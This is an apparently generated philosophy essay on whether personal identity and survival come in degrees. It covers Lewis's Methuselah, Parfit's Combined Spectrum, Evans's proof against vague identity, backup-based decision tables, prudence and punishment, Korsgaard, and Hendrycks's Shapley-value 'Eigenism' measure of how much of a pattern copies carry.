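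Lewis makes this less startling by changing how we count people. We normally count them at a particular time, and he suggests counting two people as one if they share a stage at that time. Everyone in Methuselah's body when he is 400 shares a single stage, so we count one man. This gives the right number of people in the tent, but it is harder to say who owes a debt. If Methuselah borrows money at 100, nobody who took out the loan still exists once he is past 237.

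The same thing can happen in an ordinary life if the threshold is high enough. Under Lewis's rule, with a threshold of 0.7 and an even rate of change, no person can last longer than about 38.7 years. Between the ages of 20 and 60, one person lasts from 20 to 58.7 and another from 21.3 to 60, with infinitely many others in between. With a threshold of 0.6, the limit is over 51 years, which is longer than this 40-year span, so there is only one Anna.

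Lewis used the example of Methuselah because he thought that psychological connections fade enough to put survival in doubt only in very long lives. Parfit replies in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976) that they weaken in everyone's life, even if seldom that much. He also distinguishes the two parts of the R-relation, continuity and connectedness. If every link must reach a set strength, continuity either holds or fails. Connectedness still comes in degrees, so the R-relation as a whole does too.

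Noonan argues in *Personal Identity* (2003) that replacing the artificially sharp limit of 137 years with a vaguer one would not get rid of the crowd. He imagines giving a new name to whoever is in Methuselah's place each year, from M1 to M900. If Lewis is right, M1 is definitely not M900. No two neighbours are definitely different, because so little changes in a year. But if each were definitely the same as the next, M1 would be M900, so at least one of these identities must be neither definitely true nor definitely false.

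Noonan then adds the weaker claim that, for any two successive years, some one person exists in both. Suppose the person we started with last exists in year 500. By the weaker claim, somebody exists in both year 500 and year 501. That cannot be the person we started with, so in year 500 there are two people in the same place, thinking the same thoughts. The argument works whichever year we choose. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to deny that one person always exists from one year to the next, which is hard to believe of a man who has only aged a year.

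### The Combined Spectrum

Methuselah's changes happen one after another. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit instead describes a series of possible operations, only one of which would take place, so no chain through time can connect the two ends of the series.

Parfit starts with two simpler ranges of cases. In the Psychological Spectrum, which develops an argument by Bernard Williams about fearing future pain, a surgeon flips switches that each replace a few of Parfit's memories or a little of his character with Napoleon's. In the Physical Spectrum, scientists replace 1%, 50% or 99% of his cells with exact duplicates, depending on the case, and his psychology stays the same. Someone who wants a definite answer in every case can say that Parfit survives throughout both ranges, because his brain survives in the first and his psychology in the second.

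This answer fails in the Combined Spectrum, where the new cells are unlike the old ones. Each further replacement makes the resulting person less like Parfit, in body and mind, and more like the film star Greta Garbo at 30. Near the start he would have eyes a little more like hers and would enjoy acting. At the far end, scientists destroy Parfit's brain and body and build a replica of Garbo out of new matter. We can set out the argument like this:

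1. A person's psychology depends on the brain, so the middle cases would produce mixtures of Parfit and Garbo.
2. At the near end nothing happens, and the person who wakes up is Parfit.
3. At the far end, the person who wakes up is not Parfit.
4. Neighbouring cases differ only by a few cells and a trivial psychological change.
5. If "Will that person be me?" always has a yes-or-no answer, the answer must change between two neighbouring cases.
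6. It is hard to believe that so small a difference could separate life from death, especially when nobody could ever discover where the change comes.

Parfit concludes that in the middle of the range the question has no answer, and he calls it an empty question. Someone who knew exactly which cells and mental features would carry over would know everything about what would happen.

It is hard to deny that Parfit survives when nothing happens, or that the replica of Garbo is someone else. The small steps are part of the set-up. The first premise would be false if souls carried our psychology, but the evidence from brain damage is against that. So most of the dispute is about the sixth premise. Performing the operations wouldn't settle that dispute, because the patient's beliefs about who he was would depend on which memories the scientists had given him.

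A plain similarity score works badly across this range because two strangers score about 0.67 on average, so the replica of Garbo might well pass a threshold of 0.6. The causal formula does better, since traits that come from Garbo's record add nothing to the score. If scientists replace 30% of Parfit's traits by weight, he scores 0.7, and if they replace all of them, he scores 0. But if we set a threshold at 0.5, two operations that differ by a single habit can fall on opposite sides of it.

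### Is there a hidden boundary?

Some philosophers would accept the sharp boundary. On the epistemic view of vagueness, even "heap" has an exact limit, but we don't know where it is. This view keeps logic simple, and our failure to find a boundary doesn't prove that there isn't one.

But a boundary of this kind would matter little. Parfit says that if we chose its place in the Combined Spectrum, it would be irrational to regard the case on one side as being as good as survival and the next case as being as bad as death. The same seems true if our use of the word "person" has fixed the boundary without our knowing. The boundary might make "Anna has survived" true at 58 and false at 59, but it would give her no reason to fear turning 59.

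Others say that the boundary is vague because nobody has decided exactly what "person" applies to. We accept this for heaps, and Parfit notes that we could decide to call ten grains a heap and nine not. It is harder to accept for people. Noonan considers a partly successful transplant of Brown's brain into Robinson's body, after which it is indeterminate whether the patient is Brown. If the indeterminacy lies in our words, there must have been at least two candidates for the name "Brown" before the operation, one that ends at the operation and one that survives it. So it was not settled which of them Brown meant when he said "I." The same might be true of any of us now if we will have such an operation in twenty-five years.

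Making the boundary vague still leaves sharp cutoffs at the edges of the indeterminate range. With thresholds of 0.8 and 0.5, Anna at 45 scores 0.806 and is definitely the person she was at 20. At 46 her score falls just below 0.8, and whether she is the same person becomes indeterminate. If she lived long enough, she would cross the second cutoff at 0.5. A defender can say that these cutoffs are vague too, and that the limits of that vagueness are also vague, but it would be simpler to drop the verdicts and report the score.

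### A further fact

Someone can also hold that identity is a further fact, beyond cells, traits and any relations between them. That fact may hold in one case and not in the next, however alike the two cases are. Parfit objects that people often want to accept such a fact without accepting souls. He asks what the fact could consist in if we are not separate entities. He thinks that only something that either exists or does not, like a soul, could explain a sharp boundary.

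A believer in further facts can refuse to answer, because explanations have to stop somewhere and may stop at identity. This position is consistent, but it means that identity could change between two neighbouring operations without anyone being able to detect it. The position is attractive because of how the question looks to the patient. Parfit grants that a patient who keeps passing out might be only partly in agony. But if the patient will be wide awake and feel all of the pain, most of us cannot make sense of the suggestion that he will be only *partly* me.

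### Rejecting the imagined cases

A last reply is that we should not draw conclusions from such operations at all. Quine doubted that we could ask what is logically required for someone to be the same person in unprecedented circumstances, because our words have only the force that past needs gave them. Parfit thinks Wittgenstein would have agreed. Parfit answers that this criticism would be fair if we had no reactions to the cases, but we have strong ones, and they reveal beliefs about ourselves, not just about words. We hold the same beliefs about our actual lives, so if an imagined case shows that one of them is false, we are also wrong about our actual lives. He also regards the operations as only technically impossible.

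This answer works against anyone who insists that identity must be definite in every possible case. It works less well against someone who claims only that identity is definite in actual lives, and who accepts that "person" may not apply to a man whom surgeons have turned halfway into Greta Garbo. But the clash between thresholds and transitivity also arises in ordinary lives, such as that of a woman who became less devout and lost interest in chess over forty years, so rejecting the imagined cases would not resolve it.

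## Whether survival can come in degrees

A defender of the weighted-bundle view can say that Anna at 60 is the same person as Anna at 20 to degree 0.69, without giving a yes-or-no answer. Most people would find it strange to be told this about themselves. If you drink poison, you expect either to die or to survive, not to wake up healthy but only two-thirds the same person.

This reaction rests on a simple argument. The woman of 60 and the girl of 20 seem to be either one thing or two, with nothing in between. If they are one thing, it is completely identical to itself. If they are two, neither is the other to any degree.

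### Evans's proof

The British philosopher Gareth Evans (1978), in *Can There Be Vague Objects?*, compressed an argument of this kind into a single page. He was attacking the idea that the world itself, and not just our way of describing it, contains objects with fuzzy boundaries, so that some identity statements are neither definitely true nor definitely false. Robert Williams (2006), in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, puts the proof into plain words. If "Young" names the person in Anna's school picture and "Old" names the woman of 60, it runs as follows:

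1. It is indeterminate whether Old is Young. (This is the assumption under attack.)
2. So Young has the property of being indeterminately identical to Old.
3. It is not indeterminate whether Old is Old.
4. So Old does not have the property of being indeterminately identical to Old.
5. Things that differ in a property are two things, so Old is not Young.

The second and fourth lines only turn a sentence into a statement about a property. The third is meant to be obvious. The last relies on Leibniz's law, the principle that identical things share all their properties. So if we suppose that nothing settles whether Old is Young, we can prove that she isn't. Evans adds that if whatever is indeterminate is *definitely* indeterminate, we can put "definitely" in front of every line. We can then conclude that Old is definitely not Young, which contradicts the first line.

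The proof is about indeterminacy, but a similar one works for degrees of identity. If Young is identical to Old to degree 0.69, and Old is identical to itself to degree 1, then Young and Old differ in how far they are identical to Old, so they are distinct.

Every step of the proof has its critics, and *Gareth Evans's argument against vague identity* maintains that a believer in vague objects can object to all of them. One objection is that being indeterminately identical to Old is not a genuine property. Williams answers that the proof doesn't need such a property, since we can say instead that Young is among the things indeterminately identical to Old and that Old is not.

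Other critics change the logic. Terence Parsons and Peter Woodruff accept that identical things share their properties, but not that things with different properties are always distinct. Williams finds the second principle as hard to give up as the first. Heck questions whether everything indeterminate is definitely indeterminate. Dropping that assumption removes the outright contradiction, but it helps little if every supposed case of vague identity still turns out to involve two things.

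Barnes (2008), in *Indeterminacy, identity and counterparts*, argues that the proof is invalid if we explain "determinately" in terms of counterparts, the things that stand in for an object when we ask how things might be otherwise. A statue and the clay it is made of illustrate how this might help. Considered as a statue, the object would not survive being squashed, but considered as a lump of clay, it would. Someone who thinks the statue and the clay are one object can say that the two descriptions pick out different counterparts, so there need not be two objects with different properties.

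The most popular reply is that the indeterminacy comes from our use of names. Our use of "Kilimanjaro", for example, doesn't settle exactly which rocks belong to the mountain. If we call one precise collection of rocks K1, it is indeterminate whether Kilimanjaro is K1. But each collection is either definitely K1 or definitely not, so nothing has the property of being indeterminately K1, and the second line of the proof doesn't follow from the first. A similar inference fails with numbers: there are eight planets and there could have been nine, but it doesn't follow that some number is eight and could have been nine.

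Evans could accept this, because the vagueness is now in our words. According to a University of Manchester page on David Lewis's letters, Lewis thought many readers had misunderstood Evans, whose argument ultimately supported the view that vagueness lies in language. But placing the vagueness in language is uncomfortable when the vague name is your own. If an old man is in prison for a crime committed in "his" youth, Williams finds it hard to see how anything ethically deep could depend on how we use a word. He therefore looks for a way names could be vague because the world itself is vague.

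### Three claims about degrees

Evans's proof is aimed at only one of three claims that people make when they say that survival comes in degrees:

- *Identity has degrees.* The woman of 60 is numerically identical to the girl of 20 to degree 0.69.
- *"Same person" has degrees but is not numerical identity.* It relates two person-stages, which were distinct all along.
- *Only what matters has degrees.* Identity is all-or-nothing, but we have reason to care about something else, such as psychological connectedness, which is not.

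Parfit holds that what matters in survival comes in degrees, but being the same person does not. In *Surviving, to Some Degree*, David Braddon-Mitchell and Kristie Miller argue that being the same person does come in degrees. They note that Nick Smith has defended degrees of identity itself, but they think it would be surprising if our habits of caring about the future could establish such a weighty claim.

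Braddon-Mitchell and Miller also consider how a relation between stages could have degrees. If a person is a long "worm" made up of stages, the stages might be bound together more or less firmly, or some might be parts of the worm to a lesser degree than others. They would rather posit one worm and let the answer about survival depend on which stage is asking, much as Vegemite can be tasty from one person's point of view and not from another's. But they are most attracted to the view that "Anna" picks out a single stage, and that Anna will survive if some later stage is its counterpart. Being a counterpart is a kind of similarity, so it unsurprisingly comes in degrees.

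This suits the weighted-bundle view, because a similarity score is already a relation between stages, so Evans's argument doesn't apply to it. But a defender who takes this route gives up the claim that the girl in the picture is strictly identical to the woman who is now 60. The defender must still explain why the girl should care more about her own old age than about a stranger's, if the older woman and the stranger are both distinct from her.

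### Lewis's boundary numbers

Lewis assigns degrees to a relation that is all-or-nothing on any exact definition. In his theory, which the example of Methuselah challenged, a person is a largest possible collection of stages that are all sufficiently connected to one another. Williams (2014), in *Nonclassical minds and indeterminate survival*, explains that Lewis allows a range of exact thresholds, or *boundary numbers*, for "sufficiently", because choosing any single one would be arbitrary. Relative to each boundary number, two stages either belong to one person or do not. The degree to which they belong to one person is the share of boundary numbers on which they do.

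Suppose there are only two acceptable boundary numbers and someone has an accident midweek. On the lower number, his Monday and Saturday stages belong to one man. On the higher number, one man ends at the accident and another begins. Then it is true to degree 0.5 that the man on Monday survives until Saturday.

If boundary numbers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the degree of survival equals the degree of connectedness. For example, two stages connected to degree 0.7 pass every boundary up to 0.7, which is 70% of them. Whenever two stages pass a boundary, some person contains both, because we can start with those two and keep adding any stage that is sufficiently connected to all those already included.

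The degrees match only if the acceptable boundaries are spread evenly. If they lay only between 0.5 and 0.8, Anna's connectedness of 0.69 would make her the same person to degree 0.63, and a connectedness of 0.45 would give degree 0. Nothing in Lewis's theory of persons favours either spread, so we would be choosing the even one only to make the degrees match.

### Alpha and Omega

If survival comes in degrees, we still need to know how much a given degree should matter to us. A pepple is an imaginary fruit that is half apple and half pear. If you want an apple, should you want a pepple half as much, or not at all? Philosophers who agree on Lewis's mathematics give different answers. Williams uses a story by Peter van Inwagen to ask the same question about survival.

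Alpha steps into a machine called the Cabinet, and someone we call Omega steps out. It is neither definitely true nor definitely false that Alpha is Omega, because they are psychologically connected only to degree 0.7. Before she enters, a broker offers Alpha a deal. If she pays $100 now, Omega will receive $10,000, but Alpha will have to cancel a party. Alpha is entirely selfish.

Williams assigns a value of −100 to Alpha's life before the Cabinet. The years afterwards add 100 if they are hers, the riches add another 100, and the party adds 10. On Parfit's approach, Alpha counts whatever happens to Omega at 0.7 of its value.

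| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega | Connected to degree 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invest | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −100 | −100 + 0.7 × 200 = 40 |
| Reject | −100 + 10 + 100 = 10 | −100 + 10 = −90 | −90 + 0.7 × 100 = −20 |

The first two columns recommend opposite choices, and neither describes Alpha's situation. The last recommends investing, by 40 to −20.

Parfit would use the last column and forget about identity. But suppose that Alpha insists on caring only about what happens to *her*. Williams works out when she would still get Parfit's numbers. Let s be the value of her life before the Cabinet and g the value of Omega's life afterwards. Parfit's rule gives s + 0.7g. If c is her confidence that she is Omega, self-interest gives

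c(s + g) + (1 − c)s = s + cg

If g isn't zero, the two agree only when c is 0.7. We can check this against the table, where 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−100) is 40 for investing and 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−90) is −20 for rejecting.

So caring about identity and caring about connectedness can be equivalent, but only if Alpha's confidence that she is Omega matches the degree to which it is true. On a rival theory, she should have no confidence in anything indeterminate. She would then compare −100 with −90 and turn the broker down. With these payoffs, investing is better whenever her confidence is above 0.1, so most theories that allow her some intermediate confidence would also favor it.

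Williams assumes that Parfit's advice is right, though he says he is agnostic about it. His result still helps a defender of the weighted bundle explain the purpose of a score of 0.7, which a selfish person can use to decide how much to discount. But it also makes the score harder to distinguish from ordinary doubt, since a selfish person who was simply 70% sure of surviving would make the same choice.

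### Freddie, Jenny and their backups

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller base their case for degrees of survival on the choices people might make. They consider Freddie, a miner who takes more risks when his employer has a recent backup to rebuild him from, but fewer than he would if he couldn't be killed. They suggest that he regards the rebuilt man as himself, but not entirely.

Suppose mining pays 100, going for coffee is worth 50, and there is an 80% chance the mine will collapse and kill Freddie. If it collapses, the rebuilt Freddie gets the 100. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller multiply each payoff by its probability and by the degree to which the person who receives it is Freddie.

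| | Mine collapses | No collapse | Value of mining | Value of coffee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent backup (0.9) | 100 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 | 100 × 1 × 0.2 = 20 | 92 | 50 |
| Nine-month-old backup (0.25) | 100 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20 | 100 × 1 × 0.2 = 20 | 40 | 50 |

Freddie should go down the mine if he has just been backed up, but go for coffee if his last backup was nine months ago. He should change his mind when the degree of survival falls to 0.375.

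In a harsher example, Jenny has suffered terribly since her last backup. If she carries on, she will get 5 units of value from a cup of coffee. If she destroys her body, someone who is her only to degree 0.1 will wake up as happy as she used to be and get 100 units from the same coffee.

| | Payoff × degree | Value to Jenny |
|---|---|---|
| Jenny carries on | 5 × 1 | 5 |
| The backup replaces her | 100 × 0.1 | 10 |

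Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think that, other things being equal, it would be rational for Jenny to choose the backup. Many readers will think that Jenny would be dying for the sake of a happier woman who is nearly a stranger. The arithmetic can't show which reaction is right, because it is based on the assumption that concern should shrink in proportion to the degree. If concern shrank with the square of the degree, the backup would be worth only 1 to Jenny, and she should carry on. Freddie would make the same two choices as before.

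Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, describes a similar system of "survival insurance" without appealing to degrees of survival. On his account, there were two people all along, who shared their stages until the recording. One dies in the accident and the other wakes up in a new body. The system satisfies the desire that at least one of them survive, but not the desire that both do. A miner with some of each desire might take roughly the risks Freddie does.

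### Tiny degrees and vast payoffs

If any degree of survival above zero counts, a large enough payoff can make up for a low degree. Suppose Annie could destroy her body and be replaced by someone who is her to degree 0.000000001. If her best alternative is worth 50, she should accept once the payoff is above 50 billion, which seems absurd.

Braddon-Mitchell and Miller agree that this is absurd. Their first reply is that a human being can absorb only so much benefit, and nobody like Annie could use 50 billion units. This reply is good but limited. If no human life could contain more than 10,000 units, Annie should never trade 50 of her own for anyone who is her to a degree below 0.005.

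Some imaginary creature might have no such limit. Their second reply is that people can't detect very small differences in degree, such as the one between 0.01111 and 0.01112, so some degrees are indistinguishable from zero and should count as zero. This is less convincing. Annie also can't feel the difference between a one-in-a-billion chance of death and no chance, but she could learn of it from a reliable source and take it into account. Counting a degree as zero because it is too small to notice also brings back a threshold, which degrees were supposed to let us avoid. The creature could also be Annie to degree 0.01, a degree she might well be able to detect, and offer her a payoff of a million.

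A defender could more simply deny that concern must be proportional to degree. Annie could, for example, give no weight to anyone less like her than an average stranger. But then the numbers in the tables show only how one sort of person might choose, and the case for degrees has to rest on how people actually choose.

### Compensation or doubt

Freddie's choices may not show that survival comes in degrees. Perhaps the rebuilt man is completely Freddie but has lost some memories, and Freddie wants compensation for the loss. With an older backup, he would lose more memories and so would want more pay.

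Braddon-Mitchell and Miller respond with another case. Freddie knows he will wake up from either an old backup or a fresh one, with equal probability, and must divide some benefits between the two possibilities. They say that on the compensation theory he should give more to the man restored from the old backup, who has lost more. They predict that many people would favour the man restored from the fresh one, and say that even an equal split or indifference would count against the theory. They had not yet tested this prediction.

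Indifference would not count against the view that both men are fully Freddie. On that view, a unit of benefit is worth the same to him in either case, and the lost memories are gone however he divides the benefits. Someone who simply adds up expected benefits would therefore have no reason to prefer any division. Only a clear preference for the fresh backup would support the view that survival comes in degrees.

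At nine months, Freddie's choice fits a degree of survival of 0.25, but it also fits a fixed loss of 75, since mining is then worth (100 − 75) × 0.8 + 20, which is also 40. Multiplying both payoffs by ten gives a better test. With degrees, mining is worth 400 and coffee 500, so he should still have coffee. With a fixed loss, mining is worth (1,000 − 75) × 0.8 + 200, or 940, so he should mine. A fixed amount would compensate someone for such a loss however high the stakes, but someone who regards the rebuilt man as only a quarter himself would want four times as much of everything that goes to that man.

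The other rival explanation is doubt. Freddie may think that the rebuilt man either is him or isn't, and be only 25% sure that he is. The numbers in the table would be the same. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller accept that anyone already committed to all-or-nothing survival can explain the choices this way. They object that this kind of doubt requires a hidden boundary between surviving and not surviving, and that most people have no beliefs about where it might be. They also allow that someone could read tacit beliefs into Freddie's behaviour, so we can't tell from his choices alone which explanation is right.

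Freddie's willingness to pay for information might show whether he is in doubt about surviving or expects to survive to a degree. If he is in doubt, he has a 25% chance of hearing that the rebuilt man is him, in which case he should mine and get 100, and a 75% chance of hearing that he isn't, in which case he should have coffee and get 50. The expected value is 62.5. Without the answer he gets 50, so he should pay up to 12.5 to hear it. If survival has degrees and he already knows how much the rebuilt man will remember, he has nothing more to learn and should pay nothing. People who consider such cases often feel that there is something further they would like to know. That is some evidence that they think of survival as all-or-nothing, but not that they are right.

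### Prudence and patience

If survival, or what matters in it, comes in degrees, we might expect responsibility, promises and prudence to come in degrees too. Joseph Butler used this as an objection to Locke's theory of identity. He argued that if my present self is not really the same as yesterday's, I am deceived when I charge myself with what I did yesterday or take an interest in what will happen to me tomorrow. Thomas Reid thought identity was the foundation of all rights and obligations, and so had to be fixed and precise.

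The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) describes two responses to giving up souls. What Parfit calls the Extreme Claim is that only a further fact of identity could justify special concern for our own future, so without one we have no reason for it. The Moderate Claim is that psychological continuity and connectedness give us a reason for this concern. Connectedness has degrees, so if it is part of the reason, Anna at 20 may care less about herself at 60 than about herself tomorrow.

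This appears to excuse much recklessness. Parfit considers a boy who starts to smoke, knowing and hardly caring that he may suffer for it fifty years later. He answers that we should treat such a distant future self somewhat as we treat other people. It is wrong to give someone else cancer for your own pleasure, so great imprudence is immoral even if it isn't irrational.

The yearly discount is also small. If Anna at 20 counts benefits to herself at 60 at 0.69 of their value, and the discount builds up evenly, it is less than 1% a year. Economists often use higher rates, but Williams reports John Broome's point that these often reflect other things, such as the chance of dying first or the return on an investment. The change in a person before a credit-card bill arrives is too small to justify paying interest for a holiday.

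People seem to become less patient when they expect to change. In *On Intertemporal Selfishness*, Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky (2011) had graduating students read that graduation changes a person's identity either a great deal or only a little. The students then chose between a $120 gift certificate within a week and a larger one, worth up to $240, after a year. Those who read about great change were more inclined to take the smaller certificate. In other studies, people who felt less connected to their future selves were also less willing to wait to save money on a purchase.

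Other findings suggest that the effect has limits. In *Time Preference and Personal Identity*, Shane Frederick (2003) asked people how similar they expected to be to their future selves and found no relation between their answers and how steeply they discounted future money. In *To Know and to Care*, Bartels and Urminsky (2015) found that feeling connected to one's future self reduced spending only when people also thought about what else the money could buy. It is also hard to change how connected people feel without changing what they expect to want or need.

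Even where the effect is real, weaker connectedness to one's future self can't justify all the impatience. If that were someone's only reason to take $120 now over $240 in a year, she would have to expect to be at most half the same person by then, and hardly anyone changes that much after graduating.

### Old crimes and old promises

Parfit argues that guilt can also diminish as connectedness weakens. He imagines a man of ninety, a deserving winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, who confesses that he injured a policeman in a drunken brawl when he was twenty. Parfit thinks the man may no longer deserve to be punished. He argues that a convict deserves less punishment if he is less closely connected to himself at the time of the crime, and may deserve none if the connections are very weak.

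Most people would probably want to treat the old man leniently, but their reasons may differ from Parfit's. He has done a great deal of good, he is no longer dangerous, and prison is harder at ninety. To test Parfit's reason, we can remove the good works and keep the weak connection to his youth. Suppose a man has spent seventy years in idle comfort while his tastes, opinions and memories slowly changed, and has never given the policeman a thought. He may be less connected to his youth than the prizewinner is, but it is much less obvious that he deserves leniency. The principle would also apply to credit, so if the prizewinner did his best work at forty, he would now deserve only part of the prize.

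A single score is a poor guide for a criminal court, because a court that used a weighted bundle would need different weights for each crime. For an assault, it matters whether the man still has the temper and contempt for others that led to it, not whether he still speaks French. Courts already consider character and remorse in sentencing, without questioning whether the defendant is the same person who committed the crime. *D. Parfit's Reductionism's Challenges to Criminal Law Theories* argues that the main theories of criminal law could accept identity by degrees without giving up their core principles, but rejects as inconsistent Parfit's denial that anyone can deserve punishment.

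Promises are harder to adjust, because other people rely on them. If Anna borrows 1,000 dollars at age 20, a lender who could recover only 690 dollars from her at age 60 would charge her more at the start. The more a person expected to change, the harder it would be for her to make a binding promise, although people often make promises because they expect to change.

In one of Parfit's examples, the promise is owed to a former self. A young Russian with socialist ideals expects to inherit vast estates and signs a document giving the land to the peasants. It can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them and asks her to revoke the document. Normally, the person we made a promise to can release us from it.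 But his wife may feel that she made this promise to the young man, and that the middle-aged man can't release her on his behalf.

### One life to lead

Korsgaard rejects this whole approach to unity in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency*. She is willing to suppose that Parfit is right and that no deep fact makes her identical to the person who will have her body in the future. But she argues that she still has practical rather than metaphysical reasons to regard herself as the same agent as that person.

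Korsgaard begins with a single moment. You may have conflicting desires, but you have only one body to act with, so you have to settle the conflict and act as one. The same need extends over time, because hardly anything worth doing is over in a moment. When you choose a career, a marriage or even a book to read, you count on someone to carry on with it. If you treated that person as a stranger, you could not see yourself as choosing a career. In her view, the unity of a life comes from having to lead it, so it does not weaken whenever memories fade or tastes change.

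Korsgaard is concerned with persons as agents, and she contrasts this with the utilitarian's emphasis on persons as subjects of experiences, who can be pleased or satisfied. If we think of a person as a series of experiences, we naturally ask how much the later ones resemble the earlier ones. If we think of her as someone who acts, it matters more who brought about the changes in her. Korsgaard holds that you can become very different and still be the same agent if you changed yourself, but not if wholly external forces changed you. A defender of the weighted bundle could borrow this idea to account for how a change came about, which the similarity score ignores.

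The argument works best for prudence and promises, which concern the future. Anna can't plan for her old age while treating the old woman as 69% the person she is planning for and 31% someone else. The argument's implications for the past are less clear. The man of ninety may no longer share any plan with the youth who hit the policeman, and his need to act as one agent now does not obviously make him guilty. Shared agency also doesn't require a single person, since a married couple can plan and carry out a life together and remain two people.

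The Russian is a difficult case for Korsgaard too. As a young man he made a plan for his whole life that included defeating the person he expected to become. In middle age he has another plan, which he may have reached by thinking hard about his own experience. If so, he changed himself, and by Korsgaard's standard he is still the agent who asked for the promise. His wife would then have to explain why he can't release her from it.

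## Traits shared between different people

Anna at 60 and Anna at 20 at least have a body and a life history in common. The similarity score doesn't require either, and a defender of the weighted bundle may welcome this, because she wants to say that something of a teacher can live on in a pupil. Whether it can depends on what it means for two people to share a trait. There are three possibilities:

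- *Likeness.* Each person has a trait of her own, and the traits match. Anna and Ben are both very honest, though they have never met.
- *Inheritance.* One person got the trait from the other, or both got it from a common source.
- *Overlap.* A single thing is literally part of both people.

Two people can have similar traits independently, because one influenced the other, or because they overlap, meaning that a single thing is part of both. We can distinguish these cases by asking what would happen to one person if the other were different. If Anna and Ben became honest independently, Anna would be just as honest had Ben grown up a liar. If a pupil learned honesty from Anna, he might have become a liar had she been one, but once he has learned it, she can change without affecting him. If two people overlap, destroying the shared part in one also destroys it in the other.

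Overlap, where two people have the very same trait, is harder to find than likeness or inheritance. If traits are tropes, Anna and Ben can't share one honesty, because each has their own. Relations are better candidates. On Wallace's network model, a marriage is part of both spouses, and a divorce removes it from both. Another candidate might be an address book that a couple shares and neither has memorised. But we can only call these overlap if we already accept that a marriage or an address book can be part of a person, so most claims about shared selves have to rest on likeness or inheritance.

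### Traits with histories of their own

Suppose that Anna, at 20, teaches chess to a boy called Tom. He comes to love it nearly as much as she does (0.6 to her 0.7), and he becomes honest largely through her example (0.8 to her 0.9). The rest of his character comes from elsewhere. Under the causal formula with the original weights, Tom continues Anna at 20 to degree 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.405, while Anna at 60 does so to degree 0.69.

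This works in one direction only. Anna's traits don't depend on Tom's, so she scores 0 as a continuation of him. Two sisters who learned honesty from their mother also score 0 against each other, however alike they are, because neither got it from the other.

Anna probably got her honesty from someone else, perhaps her grandmother. Her faith may have come from a parish and her chess from a school club. Each trait has a history that began before her and may continue without her. If her younger sister got her faith from Anna, she may still have it after Anna has lost it. People have passed on opposition to slavery through books and arguments for centuries, and most who hold that belief today couldn't say whom they got it from. If we trace the traits instead of the people, a person looks like a temporary combination of traits with separate histories.

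People do acquire much of their character from one another, but saying that traits pass between people can make them sound easier to transfer than they are. When Anna acts honestly, Tom notices some of what she does, and what he makes of it depends on what he is already like, so the same example might make another boy self-righteous.

It also doesn't settle how much of Anna there is in Tom. His father and a novel may also have shaped his honesty, and Anna may have influenced twenty other children. We would need a way to divide the credit.

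### Eigenism

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a way to measure how much of one individual others carry. He directs the Center for AI Safety, and his first concern is what an AI has reason to care about if people can copy, pause and merge it, but he applies the theory to humans too. An agent should judge an outcome by adding up everyone's wellbeing, weighted by how much of the agent's own pattern each of them carries:

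V = q₁b₁ + q₂b₂ + … + qₙbₙ

Here b₁ is the first individual's wellbeing and q₁ is that individual's share of the agent's pattern, which includes the agent's values, memories and relationships. Hendrycks calls the share "connectedness", but it isn't Parfit's psychological connectedness. An egoist has a share of 1 in himself and gives everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everyone the same. Hendrycks thinks that the right shares lie in between, and that they should meet six conditions:

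- An AI's hardware should not entirely determine its identity, so the same pattern on another chip is no stranger.
- The individual whose pattern it is should ordinarily have the largest share.
- The more individuals hold a piece of information, the less credit each should get for it.
- Copies should start out closely connected and become less so as they gain different memories and skills.
- Noisy transmission and long causal chains should never increase a share.
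- The shares should account for the whole pattern, with nothing left out or counted twice.

Plain mutual information, which Krakauer and colleagues used to look for the boundaries of individuals, would overstate how closely individuals are connected. Millions of language models contain the same English grammar and basic logic, so each would count as closely connected to all the rest. The measure also counts a widely held piece of a pattern once for every holder, so the shares could add up to far more than one whole pattern.

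Hendrycks therefore uses a method that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951 for dividing the credit for a joint result. If the contributors arrive one at a time, each gets credit only for what he adds to what earlier arrivals have provided. His Shapley value is the average of this credit over every possible order of arrival. An individual's share is his Shapley value divided by the total information in the pattern.

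This becomes much simpler if the pattern consists of independent pieces. Only the first carrier of a piece to arrive adds anything, and each carrier is equally likely to be first, so they divide the credit equally. If a piece contains h bits and has n carriers, each carrier gets h/n for it. We add this up over all the pieces an individual carries and divide by H, the number of bits in the whole pattern:

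q = (h₁/n₁ + h₂/n₂ + …) / H

For example, suppose A's pattern has ten equal pieces and B carries six of them. If A arrives first, A adds ten pieces and B adds none. If B arrives first, B adds six and A adds four. On average A adds seven and B adds three, so their shares are 0.7 and 0.3. The table shows what happens if someone then makes an exact copy of A.

| | Pieces carried | Plain overlap | Share before copying | Share after copying |
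|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Copy of A | 10 | 1.0 | – | 0.4 |
| B | 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

After A is copied, A and the copy equally divide the four pieces that B lacks, and A, B and the copy equally divide the other six. A's share is therefore (4/2 + 6/3)/10, or 0.4.

### What copying does to the original

Hendrycks imagines an AI that makes a thousand identical instances of itself for a large coding task and shuts down 999 of them afterwards. He compares them to the last thousand copies of *Hamlet*. Shredding 999 would be no catastrophe, since the play is destroyed only if the last copy is shredded too. The formula gives the same result, at least if everyone is doing equally well. If A, the copy and B each have a wellbeing of 10, V is 10 and stays at 10 when the copy is deleted. If A then dies too, V falls to 6, because B has only six of the ten pieces.

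He adds that deleting an instance loses little only while the instances are identical, because separate histories soon make them different individuals. The simplified formula reflects this only if A's pattern grows to include what happens to A. A copy that gains new memories and forgets nothing still has all ten original pieces, so its share of the original pattern stays the same. But if A gains five new pieces that the copy lacks, and we count them as part of the pattern, the copy's share falls from 0.4 to 4/15, or about 0.27.

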